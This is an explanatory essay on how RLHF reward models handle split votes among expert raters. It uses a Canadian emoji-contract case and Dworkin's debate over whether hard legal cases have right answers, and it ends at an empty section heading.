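# When expert raters disagree, is there a correct answer for reward models to learn?

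## How a reward model learns from raters who disagree

A reward model scores the answers an AI system produces. Developers train it on the judgments of raters, people who compare answers and pick the better one, and then use its scores to train the AI system. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule that marks an answer right or wrong, as with much legal and medical work. Even expert raters often disagree on such questions. A split vote may mean that some raters made a mistake, that the question has no single right answer, or that the result depended on which raters the developer happened to ask.

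Canadian judges, for example, disagreed about whether a thumbs-up emoji bound a farm business to a contract. In March 2021, according to CTV News' *Appeal dismissed in Sask. 'thumbs up' emoji case*, a representative of South West Terminal texted a photograph of a signed flax contract to an owner of the farm business, Achter Land & Cattle, and asked for confirmation. The owner replied with only a thumbs-up emoji. A trial judge treated the emoji as a signature and ordered Achter to pay $82,200.21 in damages. In the Court of Appeal for Saskatchewan's *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd* (2024), two judges upheld that ruling and one dissented. The majority relied on the two sides' history of making informal contracts by text, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Is an Emoji a Signature?* (2024) explains. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, the dissenting judge found too little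 basis for reading the emoji as an intention to be bound, even if the parties had agreed on the terms. The law firm Lawson Lundell notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in 2025.

Suppose a farmer in another province, where the Saskatchewan ruling does not bind the courts, describes the same facts to an AI system and asks whether the emoji counts as a signature. Answer A says yes, because the parties had made earlier deals by text. Answer B says no, because a person can send a thumbs-up to accept terms, or just to acknowledge a message, without signing anything. Both answers are competent, and A is somewhat longer. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair. A developer shows the pair to ten contract lawyers, and seven choose A.

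### From votes to labels

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the work that follows into four steps. Raters compare outputs. If several people judged the same pair, the developer combines their votes. The developer then trains a reward model on the combined votes, and uses the reward model's scores to train the AI system.

The first step already discards information. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual practice as keeping only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. It is therefore not entirely clear what the seven votes on the emoji pair mean, since a lawyer could pick A because it gets the law right or because it is the more useful reply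 to a worried farmer.

Ten votes on one pair is also unusual. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four votes on each, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on it using one of the four votes, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how groups of raters differ, found two other well-known datasets unsuitable because PRISM has a single participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores with no record of who gave them. Some developers remove contested pairs on purpose. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, scored answers automatically, kept pairs with a clear gap in score, and then dropped any pair on which a human checker disagreed with the automatic preference, a process that would probably have removed the emoji pair.

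A developer who has several votes can combine them in two ways. A hard label records only the winner, so the emoji pair goes into the training data as "A beats B", just as it would if all ten raters had chosen A. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each answer, here 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

### From labels to scores

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. To connect scores with votes, developers mostly rely on a rule from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. The rule is then

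P(a rater prefers A) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a much higher score for A gives a probability close to 1. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

Training means adjusting the reward model so that the recorded votes become as probable as possible. For one hard label, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's, the quantity to minimize (the loss) is

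loss = −ln σ(d).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2 points it falls to 0.13, and if the winner trails by 2 points it rises to 2.13. For a soft label with a share p of the votes for A, the loss weighs both outcomes:

loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

This is the "soft" form of Bradley-Terry that *Who can we trust?* (2026) sets beside the hard one. Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p, which means

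d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the emoji pair, d = ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The developer would get the same number by entering the ten lawyers' votes as ten separate hard labels, seven for A and three for B, because the ten losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss. If each pair gets only one vote, the fitted gap still settles near 0.85 as long as the data contain many similar pairs and about 70 percent of the votes on them favor the answer that resembles A.

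If the majority's choice is used as a hard label instead, p = 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. In practice, the other pairs in the data and the common practice of training for only one pass keep the gap from growing indefinitely, but the label itself does not hold it at 0.85.

### From scores to a trained system

In the last step the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the system they started with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the system that strikes the best balance, and for two answers it comes down to

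odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(d/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Take a system that started out equally likely to give either answer. With β = 1, a gap of 0.85 turns even odds into 7 to 3, and the system reproduces the lawyers' split. With β = 0.1 the odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The farmer would then get answer A practically every time and would have no way of knowing that three lawyers in ten preferred B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) contains the general warning: mistakes in combining votes can look minor in the reward model and grow large in the system trained on it.

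The people who run this last step may never see the raters' votes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used an off-the-shelf Bradley-Terry reward model for this stage and took only the prompts, not the votes, from a public preference dataset. It notes that such scores are noisy and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. Other developers skip the separate reward model and train the AI system directly on the votes, most often with direct preference optimization. That method also uses the Bradley-Terry rule, so split votes affect training in the same way.

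### Three worlds with the same score gap

The gap of 0.85 summarizes the votes correctly. Its implications for the emoji question depend on how the votes came about, and at least three quite different explanations are consistent with the votes.

In an error world, the law requires answer A, and each lawyer has a 30 percent chance of getting it wrong, through haste or a misread fact. Seven votes in ten go to A. (The votes alone do not even show that A is the right answer. If the law required B and each lawyer had a 70 percent chance of error, the count would be the same.)

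In an open-question world, the law does not require either answer. If every lawyer recognized this and picked at random, the vote would come out near 50-50, so a 70-30 split needs another cause. Suppose that six lawyers in ten see no winner and pick at random, giving each answer three votes on average, while the other four favor A because it is longer and looks more thorough. A again gets seven votes on average. Length does seem to matter to lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare pieces of AI-written legal work deliberately built to differ in quality. The lawyers chose the piece meant to be better in about 67 percent of comparisons. After regenerating the weaker pieces to reverse which one was longer, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' edge over chance was associated with length. The estimate relies on a simplifying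 assumption about how length affects choices, and length may partly be a component of quality in legal writing, since careful work covers more exceptions. Still, it shows how lawyers could consistently favor one answer to a question that the law leaves open.

In a two-schools world, every rater is careful and none chooses at random. Seventy percent of the panel belong to a school whose members judge a signature by how a reasonable onlooker would understand it, and they always choose A. The rest require a distinct act of signing and always choose B. One school may be mistaken about the law, or neither may be. Either way, 0.7 is the first school's share of the panel, and a developer who had recruited from the other school would have trained the system to have the opposite preference.

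With one vote per pair and no record of who cast it, nobody can tell from the data which of these worlds produced them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this. It describes each pair by three quantities: the overall lean of the votes, the share of responses that are really ties or abstentions that the interface forced into a choice, and the persistent disagreement, or how much raters differ in their stable leanings. Anonymous either-or votes determine the lean but leave wide ranges for the other two. For a 70-30 split, the lean is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, hidden ties can make up 0 to 60 percent of responses, and persistent disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, where 1 is the most any pair could show. The error world has no hidden ties and no persistent disagreement. The two-schools world has no hidden ties and persistent disagreement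 of 0.84, and the open-question world as described above has the maximum 60 percent hidden ties.

Collecting more anonymous votes does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 70 percent more precise. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test that uses such votes to choose between two of these worlds is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two. Their proof assumes the most favorable case for this kind of data, in which raters without a preference choose by a fair coin flip. In a related result, Shirali and colleagues show that if raters fall into types with different tastes, a developer cannot learn from anonymous votes which answers have the highest average score across the types.

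### What agreement statistics leave out

Developers check how far their raters agree and publish the figures, but the simplest of these, raw agreement, doesn't show why raters disagree. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same judgment. On the emoji pair, two lawyers drawn at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and disagree with probability 0.42 in all three worlds: the error world, the open-question world and the two-schools world.

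Raw agreement flatters raters who would often coincide by luck. Kappa, a family of statistics, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which raters would match if each chose each option as often as before but voted without looking at the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a dataset where every pair splits 70-30 and the favored answer appears first half the time, observed agreement is 0.58, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.16. Every rater in the two-schools world is perfectly consistent, though many readers would take a kappa this low as a sign of poor raters.

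Correcting for chance can make kappa low even when raters mostly agree. For *IndicIPR-QA* (2026), a set of questions on Indian intellectual property law, two annotators rated the clarity of 200 questions from 1 to 3. Both gave 198 of them a 2 or higher, but kappa was near zero. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and when almost all ratings fall at one end of the scale, chance agreement is nearly as high as observed agreement. The choice of statistic also matters. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored the same 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of only 0.49. Unlike correlation, weighted kappa falls when one marker is stricter than another.

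These figures don't show why raters differ. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged each document for compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. *AIReg-Bench* tentatively attributes the disagreement to the subjectivity of legal judgment. That may be right, but tired or badly briefed experts could have produced the same number. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct either, since raters can agree by relying on the same surface feature, a risk that Yang and colleagues raise. Coyne makes the more basic objection that using agreement to check label quality makes sense if raters are all aiming at one standard, but much less sense if their job is to represent a population whose members differ. Treating a low kappa as evidence of bad data therefore assumes that the raters had a common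 standard to agree on.

Lambert lists whether developers should treat disagreement between raters as noise or as signal among the field's open questions. In the error world, a good reward model would favor A in the emoji pair by far more than 0.85. In the open-question world, it would have no legal reason to favor A. In the two-schools world, 0.85 reflects how the ten lawyers split, and a developer might prefer to preserve that split as a spread of scores. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nearly every legal question has a right answer, even where competent lawyers disagree after reading the same materials. If the emoji question has one, either three or seven of the lawyers missed it.

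## The argument that hard cases have right answers

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a legislature that declares "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. When Tom sues to enforce it, Tim replies that signing on a Sunday made it sacrilegious. The community is deeply divided over whether it did. Very few of the legislators had this question in mind when they voted, and the legislators are now evenly split on it.

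Dworkin argues that the question may well have a right answer. He calls this view unpopular, and many lawyers would instead conclude that there is no right answer and the judge simply has to choose. He points out that it is uncertain whether Richard III murdered the princes, but it does not follow that there is no fact of the matter. Lawyers who disagree about Tom's contract might likewise be disagreeing about something that has an answer. Dworkin argues mostly by elimination, taking the arguments for "no right answer" one at a time, and only late in the essay explains what would make a legal answer right.

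### Valid, not valid, or neither

Some legal concepts determine what a judge must do. A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract, unless something else outweighs that duty, and a duty not to enforce an invalid one. Legal liability and crime work the same way, and Dworkin calls such concepts dispositive. Lawyers seem to assume that a dispositive concept always either applies or does not, even when they cannot agree which. Dworkin calls this assumption the bivalence thesis. If it is true, every case that depends on a dispositive concept has a right answer. The emoji case seems to be such a case, since a court must find either that the thumbs-up was a signature or that it was not.

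Anyone who thinks that Tom's case has no right answer has to reject bivalence, and Dworkin sees two ways to do so.

One way to deny that hard cases have right answers is to claim that there is a third category between the two options. The question "Is Tom a young man or an old man?" has no right answer if Tom is middle-aged. In the same way, a contract might be neither valid nor invalid but what Dworkin suggests calling "inchoate", and a judge would then be free to enforce it or not. A legal system could make contracts valid if both parties are over 21, invalid if either is under 16, and inchoate if the younger one is in between. Judges already have this kind of freedom in other matters, for example when a statute sets a sentence of three to five years.

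The other way is to accept that there is no third category but deny that one of the two statements is always true. If Tom is right on the border of middle age, it may be a mistake to say that he is middle-aged and also a mistake to say that he is not.

Let p be "Tom's contract is valid" and ¬p be its strict denial, which is true whenever p is false.

| Position | What "not valid" means | What can happen |
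|---|---|---|
| Bivalence | ¬p | Exactly one of p and ¬p is true |
| Third category | A separate claim, r | p and r can both be false |
| Neither true | ¬p | Sometimes neither p nor ¬p is true |

If there is a third category, the law itself gives the judge a choice, but if neither statement is true, the judge has a choice only because the law doesn't settle the point.

Dworkin appeals to how lawyers talk to argue against the third category. They treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid", and they have no working vocabulary of inchoate contracts or half-crimes. He also thinks a third category would defeat the purpose of dispositive concepts. A judge can have a duty to enforce a contract, a duty to refuse, or no duty either way, and concepts like validity are meant to rule out the last possibility. Tennis classes a serve as "in" or "out" for the same reason. The rule-makers can change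 what happens when the ball lands on the line, but the umpire will still have only two possible calls.

The University of Oxford's *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) treats this logical argument as a preliminary step in Dworkin's larger case, and points out that it works by limiting what counts as negating a legal proposition. That limit seems to be what an opponent should challenge. If "Tom's contract is valid" is short for "the law provides that Tom's contract is valid", then it and the opposite claim, "the law provides that it is not valid", can both be false, because the law may provide nothing either way. Dworkin replies that this seems obvious only to people who picture the law as a person who can say yes, say no, or stay silent, and "the law is not a person." He admits that his points about usage are not conclusive.

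He has a better reply to the legal positivists, who hold that law exists only because of things people have done, such as passing a statute or accepting a custom. Let L(p) mean that somebody has done whatever it takes to make p true. If nobody has done anything about Sunday contracts, L(p) and L(¬p) are both false, so it seems that neither p nor ¬p is true. But suppose that p is true exactly when L(p) is, as most positivists would say. Then whenever L(p) is false, p is false and ¬p is true. So if nobody has acted, the right answer in Tom's case is "not valid". To avoid this result, a positivist has to say that p can't be true without an official act, but that the lack of one doesn't make p false.

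### From disagreement to no answer

Dworkin suspects that most people who deny right answers are moved by something simpler, which is that good lawyers disagree. (He thinks that this is also the real force behind the popular argument that vague statutes leave questions open.) He calls it the argument from controversy, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reasonable lawyers still disagree about Tom's contract after they know, or agree to assume, all the hard facts.
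2. If nobody can demonstrate that a proposition is true once all the hard facts are in, it cannot be true.
3. So neither "the contract is valid" nor "the contract is not valid" is true, and the question has no right answer.

Hard facts are physical facts and facts about how people behave, including what they think and feel. To demonstrate a proposition is to give arguments that anyone who understands the language must accept or be irrational. Dworkin calls the second premise the demonstrability thesis.

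He grants the first premise for Tom's contract. That premise is strong, though, because it describes lawyers who have everything relevant in front of them and still disagree. The ten lawyers who split on the emoji pair may not meet that description, since some may have hurried or misread a fact. A split vote among raters does not by itself establish premise 1, so the argument from controversy often fails at its first premise when applied to preference data.

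Dworkin attacks the second premise, which follows from a strict empiricism on which hard facts are the only facts. If only hard facts could make a legal proposition true, and they don't, then nothing does. But if there are other facts, one of them might make the proposition true, and lawyers could still disagree about it after settling all the hard facts. Moral facts would be an example. Perhaps slavery is unjust whatever people think about it. Dworkin turns to Charles Dickens to argue that some facts are not hard facts, but he doesn't try to prove that there are moral facts.

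### The David Copperfield game

Dworkin imagines a group of Dickens scholars who agree to talk about David Copperfield as if he had been a real person. He considers three sets of rules for what they may assert.

Under the strictest rules, a player may assert something about David only if Dickens wrote it, or wrote something inconsistent with denying it. A player may deny something only if Dickens denied it, or wrote something inconsistent with asserting it. Dickens never said that David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth, and never said anything that rules it out. The players can therefore neither assert nor deny it, even though they have the whole book and so aren't missing any information. This is the kind of lopsided rule that the positivist needed.

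Under looser rules, a player may also assert whatever would very likely be true of a real person with David's known history. More questions have answers under these rules, even though Dickens's text is unchanged.

Under the loosest rules, a player may assert a statement if it fits the established story better than its denial does, because it better explains why David acted and thought as he did. Almost every question anyone would care to ask now has an answer, probably including the one about Steerforth. Dworkin thinks real literary criticism is often much closer to this version than to the stricter ones.

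The loosest version of the game depends on what Dworkin calls facts of narrative consistency, such as the fact that an affair would explain David's later conduct better than no affair would. These are not hard facts. No experiment could establish them, and neither could statistics, because nobody has had exactly David's history and character. Competent players sometimes disagree about them, but they often agree, and even when they disagree, they can tell a strong opposing argument from a weak one.

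Dworkin then imagines an empiricist philosopher who visits and tells the players that there are no facts of narrative consistency, or at least none where reasonable people disagree. If the philosopher joined in and listened for a while, he would probably come to think that one side had the better case about Steerforth, and he would be able to say why. It is hard to see why he should give up that belief, and his reasons for it, when he goes back to being a visitor. Dworkin concludes that even a machine that predicted each player's opinions from blood chemistry would not show the players' reasons to be worthless.

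Dworkin's argument seems to defeat the demonstrability thesis as a general principle. People can have real reasons for a judgment even when they cannot make every rational person accept it, as happens in arguments about novels and in marking essays. The argument is weaker for the cases that matter most here, where the players disagree. Dworkin's main evidence that the players can be right about something is the game's success, but the game succeeds largely because they agree much of the time, so its success is evidence about the questions on which they agree. When they disagree, each player has reasons, but it remains possible that neither side's reasons are better.

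The game also shows why disagreement is poor evidence of whether a question has a right answer. That depends on the rules, and players can split the same way under different rules. Under the loosest rules, seven players in ten might say that the affair took place and three that it did not, and there would probably be an answer that one group had missed. Under the strictest rules, ten players who had not thought carefully about what the rules allow could split in the same proportion over a question with no answer.

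Dworkin accepts a version of this. He says that whether Tom's question has an answer depends on which kind of game the legal system resembles, and that is a question of fact about each system. If a country's lawyers played by the strictest rules, many legal questions there would have no right answer. Dworkin therefore has to show that British and American lawyers do not play that way.

### What would make an answer right

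The positive half of his theory describes how they do play. A legal proposition is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for it than for its contrary, and false if the reverse holds. The justification is a political theory, a set of principles that would explain why the statutes and decisions everyone accepts are as they are. These theories can be better or worse on two dimensions.

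The first dimension is fit. Roughly, one theory fits better than another if somebody who believed and acted on it would enact more of the settled law. The second is political morality. If two theories fit equally well, the better one is whichever comes closer to describing the rights people really have.

Dworkin does not work Tom's case through to a result, but a lawyer would begin by comparing theories of what the legislature meant to do. One theory might be that it meant to protect a day of rest, and another that it meant to stop people from trading in things that insult religion, such as stolen relics. The lawyer would ask which theory accounts for more of the settled law. If other statutes in the same country let shops and markets open on Sundays, the day-of-rest theory would not fit them well, and Tom would have the better case. If the two theories fit the settled law equally well, the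 lawyer would have to ask which gives a better account of what the state may forbid people to do.

In *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, Dyzenhaus (2022) describes an ideal judge who draws from the existing law the theory that shows it in its best moral light. The "right answer" is whatever answer that theory gives. On this view, it is the answer that a judge who made no mistakes would reach, even if no actual judge could prove it and most judges would reach a different one.

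In the master's thesis *No Right Answer*, Conter (1980) rejects the whole hypothesis as untenable. One objection is that Dworkin's "theory of rights" is a set of constraints that any theory of rights would have to meet, rather than a theory itself. If so, more than one theory might meet them, and two of those might give different answers about Tom. Dworkin would presumably reply that one of the two must still be morally better, which relies heavily on the second dimension.

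A skeptic about morality will say that it cannot settle hard cases. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that moral properties, if they existed, would be unlike anything else in nature, because simply knowing about them would give anyone a reason to act. He concluded that there are no such properties and that moral judgments are systematically mistaken. Dworkin concedes that if no political theory is morally superior to any other, only fit with settled law can decide between them, and a case in which two theories fit equally well has no right answer.

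Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, offers two replies on Dworkin's behalf. The first is that nobody can deny a moral claim from outside morality, because the denial is itself a moral judgment. To deny that abortion is always wrong, for example, is to say that it is sometimes permissible. This reply does not seem to work against somebody who thinks that neither claim is true, because it assumes bivalence about morality, which requires one of them to be true.

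Guest's other reply is a moral argument against asking for proof. If moral claims needed outside demonstration to be true, he argues, either no moral claim would count as true and people could make up their values as they pleased, or convention would decide what was right and leave no room for personal conscience. This is a good reason not to apply laboratory standards to questions of value, but a person could accept all of it and still believe that some hard moral questions have no single right answer. Guest allows that some judgments of value have no right answer. He doubts that there is one about whether Beethoven was greater than da Vinci, and thinks that two ways of playing a Bach partita might be equally unsurpassable. His hunch is that this happens more in art than in morals.

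### Why Dworkin thinks ties are rare

Even under the loosest rules of the Copperfield game, some questions have no answer, such as whether David had type A blood. Nothing in the novel makes one blood type more likely than another, so the players should neither assert that he did nor deny it. Dworkin suggests that whether a question is like this depends on how much Dickens wrote, since a longer and denser book settles more, and on what the question is about. Blood type has nothing to do with character, so even a very long novel would be little help.

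Dworkin applies both points to law. Two political theories might easily fit a legal system equally well if it is young and has few settled rules, or if it covers only a small part of life, because there is not much for them to fit. A modern legal system has an enormous stock of statutes and decisions, so he thinks a tie between two theories different enough to disagree about Tom is possible but "so rare as to be exotic". If one did occur, political morality would probably break it. A utilitarian, for instance, would be astonished to find two sets of rules with exactly the same balance of pleasure over pain. For theories based on a right to equal concern and respect, Dworkin finds it hard to say what a tie would mean. If such theories leave a question open, he says, the cause must be some more puzzling kind of indeterminacy.

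Dworkin argues that counting ties in law reports, meaning cases where neither side has the better argument, would not settle whether hard cases have right answers, because scholars would never agree on which cases were ties. Judges argue that one side has the better case in both majority opinions and dissents. He concludes that a critic needs a philosophical argument, and he admits that he has not ruled one out.

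There are at least two reasons to be less confident than he is. First, the argument treats fit like weight on a very fine scale, on which two different objects almost never balance exactly. If we can only say that one theory fits better than another, worse, or about as well, then "about as well" could be a common result, and more law would not necessarily help, because much of it might support both sides.

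The second is that hard cases are not a random sample of legal questions. Dworkin's claim is about how likely a tie is before anyone looks at the particular case, but experts are more likely to disagree when a case is close. Suppose, for illustration, that one legal question in 1,000 has no right answer, that such questions always split a panel of experts, and that 1 percent of all other questions split the panel too. Out of 100,000 questions, the panel would split on 100 that have no right answer and 999 that have one. About 9 percent of the split questions would then have no right answer, roughly ninety times the rate among all questions. The true figures could be very different. But ties can be rare in the law as a whole and still be fairly common among the questions that divide experts, which are the ones that matter to a developer with a contested preference pair.

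### Do judges act as if there were an answer?

Dworkin's opponents usually think that the law settles some questions and leaves others open. *Is the Right Answers Thesis Superfluous?* (2010) illustrates this ordinary positivist picture with the US Constitution, which requires two witnesses for a treason conviction. On the same picture, the legal materials in 2010 gave no determinate answer about whether the Constitution forbade Proposition 8, a California ballot measure, and there would be one only when the Supreme Court ruled. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the leading modern positivist, also thought the law "indeterminate or incomplete" in places and believed that judges there use a limited power to make law. *Dworkin as Quixote* criticizes Dworkin for spending his energy attacking a stronger doctrine that few of his targets held, on which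 no standards bind a judge in a hard case. The dispute is therefore fairly narrow. Both sides agree that a judge in a hard case must rule out many answers, but they disagree about whether the law ever leaves more than one.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin pointed to how judges argue to try to settle whether hard cases have right answers. One example is *Riggs v Palmer* (New York, 1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him property in a will. The statute on wills, read literally, let Elmer inherit. The majority held that he could not, partly because the legislators would not have wanted a murderer to profit. The dissenting judge would have applied the statute as written. As Dworkin reads the case, the judges knew all the facts about Elmer and still disagreed about whether the words of a statute or the intention behind them make something law. He calls this a theoretical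 disagreement.

Such disagreements are awkward for positivists, who say that the tests for what counts as law are the ones officials share. On this view, if judges do not share a test, there is no fact about which test is correct, yet the judges in *Riggs* wrote as though there were one.

Leiter (2009), in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, answers that judges who write this way are either insincere or mistaken. Some know, at least dimly, that existing law doesn't settle the case, and are arguing about what the law should be. Others sincerely believe that there is an answer and are wrong. Leiter says that this is easy to accept because theoretical disagreements are so rare. By his account, the disputes that people bring to lawyers outnumber the judgments of the highest court by something like a million to one, and most end early because lawyers agree on the law. He reports that US federal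 courts resolved only 9,858 of 236,256 cases at trial in 2007. That figure is weak evidence of agreement, since people also settle to save money. But it is hard to believe that lawyers could advise clients at all if most legal questions were like *Riggs*.

Leiter also examined whether the judges in *Riggs* meant what they wrote. Robert Earl, who wrote for the majority, had dissented a year earlier when the same court let a convict keep his property. Leiter suggests that Earl, having lost that argument, needed another way to reach the result he wanted. John Gray, the dissenter, read the statute literally in *Riggs*, but in an opinion issued the same day in *Bockes v Wemple*, he called the legislature's intention the great principle of interpretation. Leiter thinks Gray's strong views on property rights explain his vote in *Riggs* better than any theory of statutes does.

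The evidence against Gray is weaker than it looks. Under the *Wemple* opinion, judges should also take words in their ordinary sense unless the result would be absurd or harmful, and Gray may not have thought it absurd to let Elmer inherit, since he had already been punished under the criminal law. It is harder to dismiss the broader point that if judges choose their methods to suit their conclusions, the confident tone of their opinions is not good evidence that they have found an answer.

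*How to Answer Dworkin's Argument from Theoretical Disagreement* (Watson 2023) reports an objection to Leiter from the philosophers Dale Smith and Barbara Baum Levenbook that lawyers can agree about nearly every case while disagreeing about why. One lawyer might follow the words of a statute and another the legislators' purpose, and nobody notices the difference as long as both lead to the same result. So neither agreement nor disagreement about outcomes settles whether lawyers share a standard. A further objection is that cases like *Riggs*, though perhaps a small fraction of legal disputes, are numerous and prominent, and it would be odd if judges were confused or insincere in all of them.

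Watson tries to defend the positivists without faulting the judges. He argues that judges share a coarse standard. They all accept that a statute contributes its meaning to the law and that a precedent contributes its holding, the rule for which it stands, but they differ over what a statute's meaning consists in. The shared standard settles most cases and leaves the answer open in the rest. In those open cases, judges still write as if the law required their decision, because their job requires them to write that way. Watson thinks that lawyers know this and read such passages as arguments for what the court should do. He assumes a positivist view of law, so he shows only that positivists can explain cases like *Riggs*, not that those cases have no right answer.

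Even so, his explanation weakens part of Dworkin's case. Dworkin's main evidence for bivalence was that lawyers talk as if a contract must be either valid or not. If their role calls for talking this way whatever they believe, they would do so even in a legal system with many open questions. The Saskatchewan judges had to either uphold or overturn the ruling against the farm business, and could not rule that the law left the question open. Raters who must choose between answer A and answer B are in a similar position, even if they think the question is open.

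## How a question can lack a right answer

A question is indeterminate if the standard that governs it does not require one answer over the others. Dworkin thought this almost never happens in a mature legal system. Other legal philosophers have described several ways it could happen, and the most familiar starts with the words legislators use.

### Vague words

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that every general word must have a core of standard cases where nobody doubts that it applies, or people could not communicate. Other cases fall in a "penumbra of debatable cases", which have some features of the standard ones and lack others. Somebody has to decide whether roller skates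 count, and they cannot do so by logic alone. Hart later called this feature of general words open texture.

"Signature" works the same way. A name in ink at the bottom of a contract is a standard case. A thumbs-up emoji resembles it in that it comes from an identifiable sender and may express acceptance. But it contains no name, and people also send it for many other reasons.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with an example from the core meaning of "vehicle". In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) recounts that Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule keeps this one out. Fuller used the case to argue that the language of a rule never determines a legal outcome by itself. Hart later accepted part of this argument. According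 to Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, he wrote that the obvious or agreed purpose of a rule can settle a case that its words leave open.

Dworkin took the same idea further, arguing that vague words need not make the law vague, because lawyers also have rules for interpreting statutes. One rule might limit "sacrilegious" to the contracts that most of the legislators had in mind, or would have wanted to include if asked. Under a more cautious rule, a contract would count as sacrilegious only if it indisputably is. Whether Tom's Sunday contract is sacrilegious is disputable, so under this rule it would be valid, even though the word is vague.

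Dworkin anticipated the objection that lawyers can also disagree about which contracts are indisputably sacrilegious. His opponent sorts statements into true, false, and neither true nor false. If "this contract is sacrilegious" is neither, then it is not true, and under the cautious rule the judge treats it as false. The opponent's scheme leaves no room for further doubt. Dworkin admits in a footnote that a judge might still be unsure whether the statement is true, but he considers this a problem for that scheme.

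Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, replies that Dworkin faces this difficulty too. The opponent can drop the three-way scheme and claim only that it is sometimes unclear whether a contract is sacrilegious. It will then sometimes also be unclear whether a contract is clearly sacrilegious, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The cautious rule reduces the doubtful cases without eliminating them. Endicott's book *Vagueness in Law* (2000) extends the point to the other resources lawyers use to interpret a statute, which are commonly vague as well.

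Developers who write instructions for raters face the same problem. Suppose a developer tells raters to reject any answer that gives specific legal advice. One answer to the farmer explains the Saskatchewan ruling, and another also says that a court would probably treat the farmer's own message the same way. Raters disagree about whether the addition is specific advice, so the developer tells them to treat doubtful cases as advice. This will settle some pairs, but raters may now disagree about which cases are doubtful.

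### A million concerts

Endicott's main argument relies on an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox. A man with no hair is bald, and it seems that a bald man who gains one hair is still bald. But repeating that step 150,000 times leads to the false conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

Endicott imagines such a case coming before Hercules, the judge of superhuman ability whom Dworkin invented to illustrate his theory. A British statute allowed the police to stop a "rave" if the music was likely to cause serious distress to local people. In Endicott's case, a million organizers are in court for disobeying an order to turn off their music. Their concerts were identical, except that each was quieter than the one before by an amount nobody could hear. The first caused serious distress across Shropshire, and the last was "Greensleeves" played on a Walkman. Hercules has to convict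 the first organizer and acquit the last, so at some point he must convict one and acquit the next. His theory of law requires a principle that justifies treating those two differently, but they did practically the same thing.

Hercules could choose something measurable, such as the last concert half the neighbors would call distressing. Endicott answers that a difference this accidental could not justify convicting one person and acquitting another. A defender of Dworkin might say that the law often draws slightly arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, because some line is better than none. Endicott accepts that precise readings are sometimes right. A magistrate might sensibly read a rule that cyclists must use lights "after dark" as referring to the exact times the law sets for cars. But where the law gives no such time or number, many lines would serve equally well, and the need for a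 line doesn't determine which one to draw.

So some of the million cases have no right answer, unless there is a sharp line that nobody can detect. Endicott acknowledges that the argument does not identify which ones. It also does not show that such cases are common in real courts.

Precise words can leave questions open too. An Ontario regulation prohibited people in the Ottawa area from catching any bullfrog unless its tibia, or shin bone, was at least five centimeters long. Endicott asks about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below it, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimeters with a ruler and six with a tape. He calls this incompleteness. A developer who replaces "brief" with "under 200 words" will have the same problem when an answer has 190 words of text and a 30-word table.

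### Gaps and conflicts

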